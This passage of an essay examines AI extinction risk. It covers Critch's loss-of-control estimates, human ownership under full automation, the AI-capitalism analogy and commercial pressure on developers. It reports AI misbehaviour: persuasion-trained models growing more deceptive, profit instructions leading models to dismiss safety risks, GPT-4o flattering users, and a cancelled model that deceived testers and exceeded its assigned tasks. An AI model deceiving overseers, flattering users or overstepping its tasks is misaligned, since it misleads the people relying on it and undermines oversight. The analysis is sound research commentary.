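By October 2024, Critch was much more pessimistic. He estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. In that scenario, pollution, shortages or war would then kill everyone, most likely between 2040 and 2050.

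Critch confirmed that the two outcomes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to 85%. The 50% for industrial risk applies only to futures in which people survive the arrival of AGI. Those futures have a probability of 65%, so his forecast implies that about 77% of them would still end in extinction. An early version mistakenly gave 80% of the industrial risk, the share expected between 2030 and 2040, as "44%". Critch later used the correct figure, 40%.

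In 2021 Critch gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single AI system and 10% or more to a race between societies. The 2024 figures cover slightly different events, and "10% or more" has no upper limit, but the change is still large. He did not derive either set of figures from a model. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other people's estimates of an AI catastrophe, from about 10% to 99.99%. It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose range is 10–20%, as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Critch's 2024 figures are best read as a record of how worried he was at the time.

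He worried partly because of what he calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI developers feel this way. His colleagues may be unrepresentative, but the danger doesn't depend on a majority holding this view, because an AI that faithfully obeyed one such developer would still be dangerous to everyone else.

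Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people and have little use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital company loses its business if its patients die or become destitute, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for them. Critch wants people to act like a special interest group that bends regulation in its own favour. He started a company that collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

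One reader asked how people could keep regulation on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said the aim was to keep some of that power. Another reader feared that other industries would grow so large that they took the resources healthcare needed. American farmers are a mildly encouraging precedent, because they make up less than 2% of the country's workers and have kept their subsidies for generations. But farmers own land and vote, so their example shows what a small group can do with power it already has. Hospitals also need patients who can pay, so the remedy would have to come with some way of giving people an income.

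### Would human ownership last?

The simplest reply to all these scenarios is that people own the companies and could live on the profits. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts this would last, and compares today's shareholders to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats began with most of the wealth and control of the government, but lost their dominant position within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

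Millidge gives several reasons:

- The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, railways and mines.
- Landowners could not buy a share of every new business, and many of the best ones grew from their own profits without needing outside investors.
- Managers knew far more about a business than its shareholders did, so they had most of the real control.

Old owners also have to capture nearly all new wealth to keep their share. If 1% of their share goes to newcomers in each round of investment, they lose half of it after about 70 rounds.

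This is a good argument that today's shareholders could lose out to newcomers, but a weaker one that people as a whole would. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people and could legally own factories. Wealth that one shareholder loses now goes to another person, a government or an institution run by people. Machines could get it only if the law let them own property, or if they controlled companies so completely that legal ownership no longer mattered. Managers' advantage over shareholders suggests how such control could begin.

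People could also lose a share of the economy without losing everything. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, is still one of the richest in Britain because it owns valuable land in central London. Millidge himself expects that people could live much better than today even as their share shrank over decades or centuries. He also sees little commercial reason to build AI systems with long-term goals of their own, and thinks the law should prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

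Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect human ownership to last but become extremely concentrated. They think full automation would probably make inequality grow without limit, until the descendants of the most patient and skilful AI investors owned almost everything. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich pull ahead because they save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think this was probably wrong about the past, when accumulation limited itself because tools such as hammers lose value if there aren't enough workers to use them. Robots would remove that limit by supplying the labour.

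The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital goods. Suppose owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%, and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on capital relative to wages falls to a quarter of its former level, and owners' share drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, the relative return falls by only about 30%, and owners' share rises to almost 49%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, notes that most estimates are well below 1, but finds it plausible that robots able to do enough of workers' tasks would raise the elasticity. Past estimates can't show whether they would, because they come from economies in which machines still needed people.

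Millidge disagrees with Trammell and Patel about who ends up in charge. With heirs in charge, the economy would still serve a few people, though it would no longer need most. For a person without property, the practical difference between heirs and machines might be small, since a distant heir could be as indifferent as a machine. But an heir who owned the world's farmland could choose to feed people, and voters or rivals could put pressure on that heir.

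### What still needs people in late 2026

Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. A sensible measure has to cover the whole supply chain, because a factory that runs with hardly any staff may still depend on mines, power stations and parts makers that employ thousands.

Software has come closest to running without people. In late 2026, AI agents write much of the new code at leading technology companies and can complete long tasks without help. They also do a growing share of the research for the next AI systems. People still choose most of the goals, approve the spending, check important changes and carry the legal responsibility. Parts of the first two steps in Critch's story have happened, and AI engineers have arrived earlier than AI managers. No group of companies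 has reached the third step, in which firms can supply one another with everything they need without the rest of the economy.

Physical industry depends on people far more. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Roughly 3.6 billion people had jobs that year, more than 700 for each robot. Most of those robots repeat a few movements in a prepared space. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for decades, and parts of its factories can run unattended for weeks. But people design the machines, install them, repair them and make many of the parts. Driverless trucks carry ore in Australian mines, but staff in distant control rooms monitor them and mechanics maintain them. Elsewhere, tens of millions of people still mine with simple tools.

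AI itself relies on this human work. Factories print the most advanced chips with machines that each contain more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Specialist engineers assemble and maintain these machines on site. Electricians wire the data centres, and construction crews build the power lines. An AI system that could write all its own software would still stop when its hardware wore out, unless machines could also do these jobs.

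An economy that depends on some people could still run without most of them. If machines did 99 of every 100 hours of necessary work, the existing workforce could support an economy up to 100 times as large. The people who did the remaining hour could bring it to a halt, but everyone else would have lost that power. If the engineers who maintain chip-making machines went on strike today, AI companies would soon run short of new chips. If call-centre workers went on strike, their employer might replace them with software during the strike.

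## What the comparison with capitalism shows about AI risk

No economy has yet run without people, so arguments about advanced AI often rely on comparisons with things that already exist. Writers have compared AI with capitalism both to dismiss fears about AI and to support them.

### What makes an analogy strong

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect that until then only morphine had produced. The compound's chemical structure was also like morphine's, so Schaumann guessed that it would relieve pain too, and it did. In 1785, by contrast, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, but a planet can do both without having air or water.

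The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses both examples and describes Mary Hesse's two conditions for an argument from analogy. The shared features should help to cause the inferred feature in the familiar case, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that cause. The first condition is a little too strict, because Benjamin Franklin made a correct prediction without knowing the cause. He used a list of similarities between lightning and electricity to predict that metal points would attract lightning. But he treated the list only as a reason to do the experiment.

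Firms and AI systems may have a relevant cause in common. A process that pushes up a measure tends to sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out if doing so raises the score, whether people or computer chips carry out the process. Other similarities, such as being frightening or often coming from the same place, are irrelevant.

### Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

In 2017 Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a strawberry-picking machine that improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Later that year the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technologists found this plausible because technology companies already behave like the machine. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and become monopolies. Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people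 with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang says such companies lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image". Critics took him to be making this argument:

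1. The AI in these stories pursues one goal without limit and never asks whether it should.
2. Technology companies already behave this way.
3. So people in the industry who fear AI are projecting their own companies' faults onto it.
4. So runaway capitalism is the real danger, and superintelligent AI is not.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that companies and future AI systems may be alike, because both push hard for a single measure. He argues that this doesn't show such AI is impossible, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that fusion power plants are impossible. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts quick diagnoses of projection. He describes therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them herself, and are shocked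 to learn that the husband is abusing the children. He also says that the fear of AI didn't start in Silicon Valley. Its early proponents were Yudkowsky and Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and the technology industry became interested later.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Two excellent contemporary writers*, objects to a different step in Chiang's argument. He reads Chiang as saying that, of the two, only capitalism is dangerous, because it exists and superintelligent AI does not. Häggström calls this a non sequitur. People who live downstream of an unfinished dam have good reason to check its design, even though it can't flood anyone yet.

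The resemblance may even count against Chiang, because if it comes from a shared cause, the harm that companies do is some reason to expect harm from AI. If the resemblance is superficial, we can't learn anything about AI from it.

Several readers of Alexander's reply defended Chiang. According to one, his point was that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. That argument is about companies, and it holds even if AI is dangerous too. This reading also fits much of the essay, including Chiang's complaint that Google, Facebook and Amazon avoid competition law because they don't raise prices for consumers. But Chiang also expresses doubts about AI risk, writing that people's fears are probably genuine but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Locus' *Blinks* (2021) quotes the subtitle of a later essay of his, which says that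 the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, "will probably never come".

Those doubts have separate grounds. Chiang thinks superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, such as a machine that only proves theorems. One reader replied that, if so, it is odd to assume most forms would be safe.

Chiang also writes that he used to find it odd that the AIs in these stories could outwit humanity yet never ask whether what they were doing was a good idea, until he realised that companies already behave this way. In his account, people inside a company may see that it is doing harm, but the company carries on because it gains nothing by acting on what they know. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline. An AI could likewise understand what people value and have no reason to act on it.

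### Have people already learned to live with such systems?

Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell think people should worry less about a future superintelligence and more about the systems already around them. Shalizi's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that the singularity has already happened and was the industrial revolution. It produced markets and modern bureaucracies, which in his view have a drive to expand but no purpose.

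*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) extended the idea to large language models. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, shoggoths are shapeless monsters that were created as servants and rebelled against their makers. People in the AI industry jokingly use the name for what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Farrell and Shalizi reply that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind.

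These systems all reduce a mass of human knowledge to something people can use, as prices do in Hayek's account of markets. A language model does something similar with text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

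Simplifying always loses information, and some people profit from the loss. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain in 19th-century Chicago was sorted into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

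A reassuring argument about AI can start from this comparison:

1. Markets and bureaucracies are vast systems that nobody fully understands and that care about no one.
2. People have lived with them for two centuries and gained some control over them.
3. AI is another system of this kind.
4. So people can live with AI, even when it is far more advanced.

Farrell (2023) comes close to this conclusion in *Shoggoths amongst us* when he writes that someone who properly understands these systems will "stop worrying about the Singularity". But he also calls the older systems terrifying. Farrell and colleagues stress that controls such as libel law and deposit insurance took sustained effort and continual revision.

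Living with these systems has also been disastrous at times. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), by the economist Brad DeLong, gives the bureaucracy that carried out the Holocaust as an example. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

The second premise also conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions serve people partly because they need people. They write that even the worst systems of the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, and that AI could remove that limit.

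In the past, people's control depended only partly on their being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies typically spend more on pensions than on schools, partly because retired people vote. But votes have an effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and governments have always needed people for those jobs.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can take over bureaucrats' work, because many of the choices bureaucrats make have no correct answer. During the Second World War, for example, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula could settle that, so officials at every level had to keep adjusting to one another. Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models do worst in rare or new situations, whereas a good official can notice when a rule doesn't fit the case.

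If they are right, governments will continue to need officials who can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. But a machine can still make a choice that has no correct answer, and a ruler who valued obedience more than good judgement might be satisfied with what it chose.

The third premise is also narrower than it seems. Farrell and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat today's large models as intelligent agents, but they accept that future systems could be agents and would then raise separate questions. Their comparison therefore offers little reassurance about advanced AI. Even software that isn't an agent could weaken people's control by replacing the clerks and soldiers who can now refuse an order.

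### Profit as a badly specified goal

A more promising argument starts from a cause of harm that firms and AI systems may share. Firms pursue profit, which leaves out some of what people value, and they do harm when profit conflicts with those other things. Developers train AI systems to score well on measures that also leave out some of what people value. So AI systems will probably do harm when those measures conflict with human welfare, and more capable systems will do more harm.

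The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* supports the middle of this argument. Its simulations trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, with these results:

| Goal | Improvement | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Vote share | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models behaved this way even when instructed to be truthful. The figures are relative increases, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting point.

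Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator said they were still below the level the company had to report. In some trials, So also instructed the models to maximise profitability, while avoiding both raising false alarms and missing serious risks.

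Across 3,600 trials, the instruction reduced how often models recommended telling the board, from 74.4% of cases to 60.5%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk, but with the instruction they more often used financial reasons to dismiss it. They also rated the same facts as less severe.

The effect varied widely between models, and three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, barely changed their judgements. It also wasn't specific to profit. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise growth or efficiency increased the share of cases where a model dismissed the risk by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for profit and 0.6 for safety. All the documents in the main experiment were borderline. When a violation was obvious, every model reported it whatever its instructions.

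These models learned from human writing, much of it about business, so they may have been imitating managers. If so, the experiment shows that AI can pick up corporate habits, but it is weaker evidence that any system with a narrow goal would develop them.

Most corporate harm also differs from the harm in Musk's story. A company that pollutes a river harms other people but gives its owners the profit they asked for, whereas an AI that covers the Earth in strawberries gives nobody what they asked for. The American bank Wells Fargo is a closer parallel. Its managers set sales targets, and employees met them by opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle the resulting investigations. Such cases show that a badly chosen target can hurt the people who set it, but not how bad the damage from an advanced AI could get, because the AI might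 not have the limits that a company's staff have.

### How commercial pressure affects AI developers

Companies build most advanced AI, so economic incentives can affect it directly. This causal claim does not depend on any similarity between AI and capitalism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad model falls on people who neither make nor use it. Developers therefore have reason to do less safety work than would be best for everyone.

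One of the clearest examples comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trials suggested that users liked it. After complaints, the company withdrew the update within days.

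The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully. Even so, the policy is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because it allows OpenAI's safety requirements to change in response to what its rivals do.

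Other evidence is more ambiguous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a CNBC report from May 2025 in which experts said Silicon Valley was putting products ahead of safety. The paper argues that AI start-ups face extra pressure because many are losing money quickly and may not survive. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) blamed competition for producing chatbots that say whatever keeps users talking. These are informed opinions, but they don't measure how much competition matters. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some companies' models play down controversies about their makers. This looks like commercial influence, but the paper's experiments can't establish the cause.

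In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. Players raced in pairs, choosing between safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

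The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. But every game was a race, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI developer can put many other people at risk.

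Some evidence supports the other side. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it the following month. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it did so because the model fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help, but in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

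This shows that a leading developer can hold back a valuable model in the middle of a race, but OpenAI may not have given up profit to do so. The company had released several other models that month, and customers would not want an agent that deceived them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have benefits of their own. Commercial pressure is therefore most worrying when a fault pleases customers, as flattery can, or harms people who aren't customers.

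### Changing goals or changing the rules

People who mainly fear a badly specified goal tend to favour changing the AI system itself, through better training and testing. The three models that resisted the profit instruction suggest that this can work, at least in simple cases. Chiang wants companies to change their goals too, and to stop treating market share as a reason to ignore everything else. He also wants governments to regulate companies, because companies lack insight.

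Farrell and Shalizi put more weight on institutions and political argument about who gains and who loses. Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Critch's stories of competing automated firms illustrate why.

One way to change the rules is to require developers to buy insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a start-up worth $1 billion can lose only $1 billion before it goes bankrupt, so the test saves it $10 million on average, which is less than the test costs. If the law required insurance for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $200 million without the test and $100 million with it. The company would then save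 $80 million by testing, after paying for the test. This works only if insurers can judge how much the test reduces the risk, and no insurer could cover human extinction.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading developers collaborate on safety research. This could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, though companies might also use such cooperation to limit competition in other ways. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the value of beating a rival. Insurance mainly addresses the harm to others, while an agreement among developers could also reduce the value of finishing first.

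New rules would still depend on technical work. A government could ban the release of any model that deceives its testers, which would make OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra a legal requirement for everyone. But regulators could enforce the ban only against models whose deception the tests had caught.
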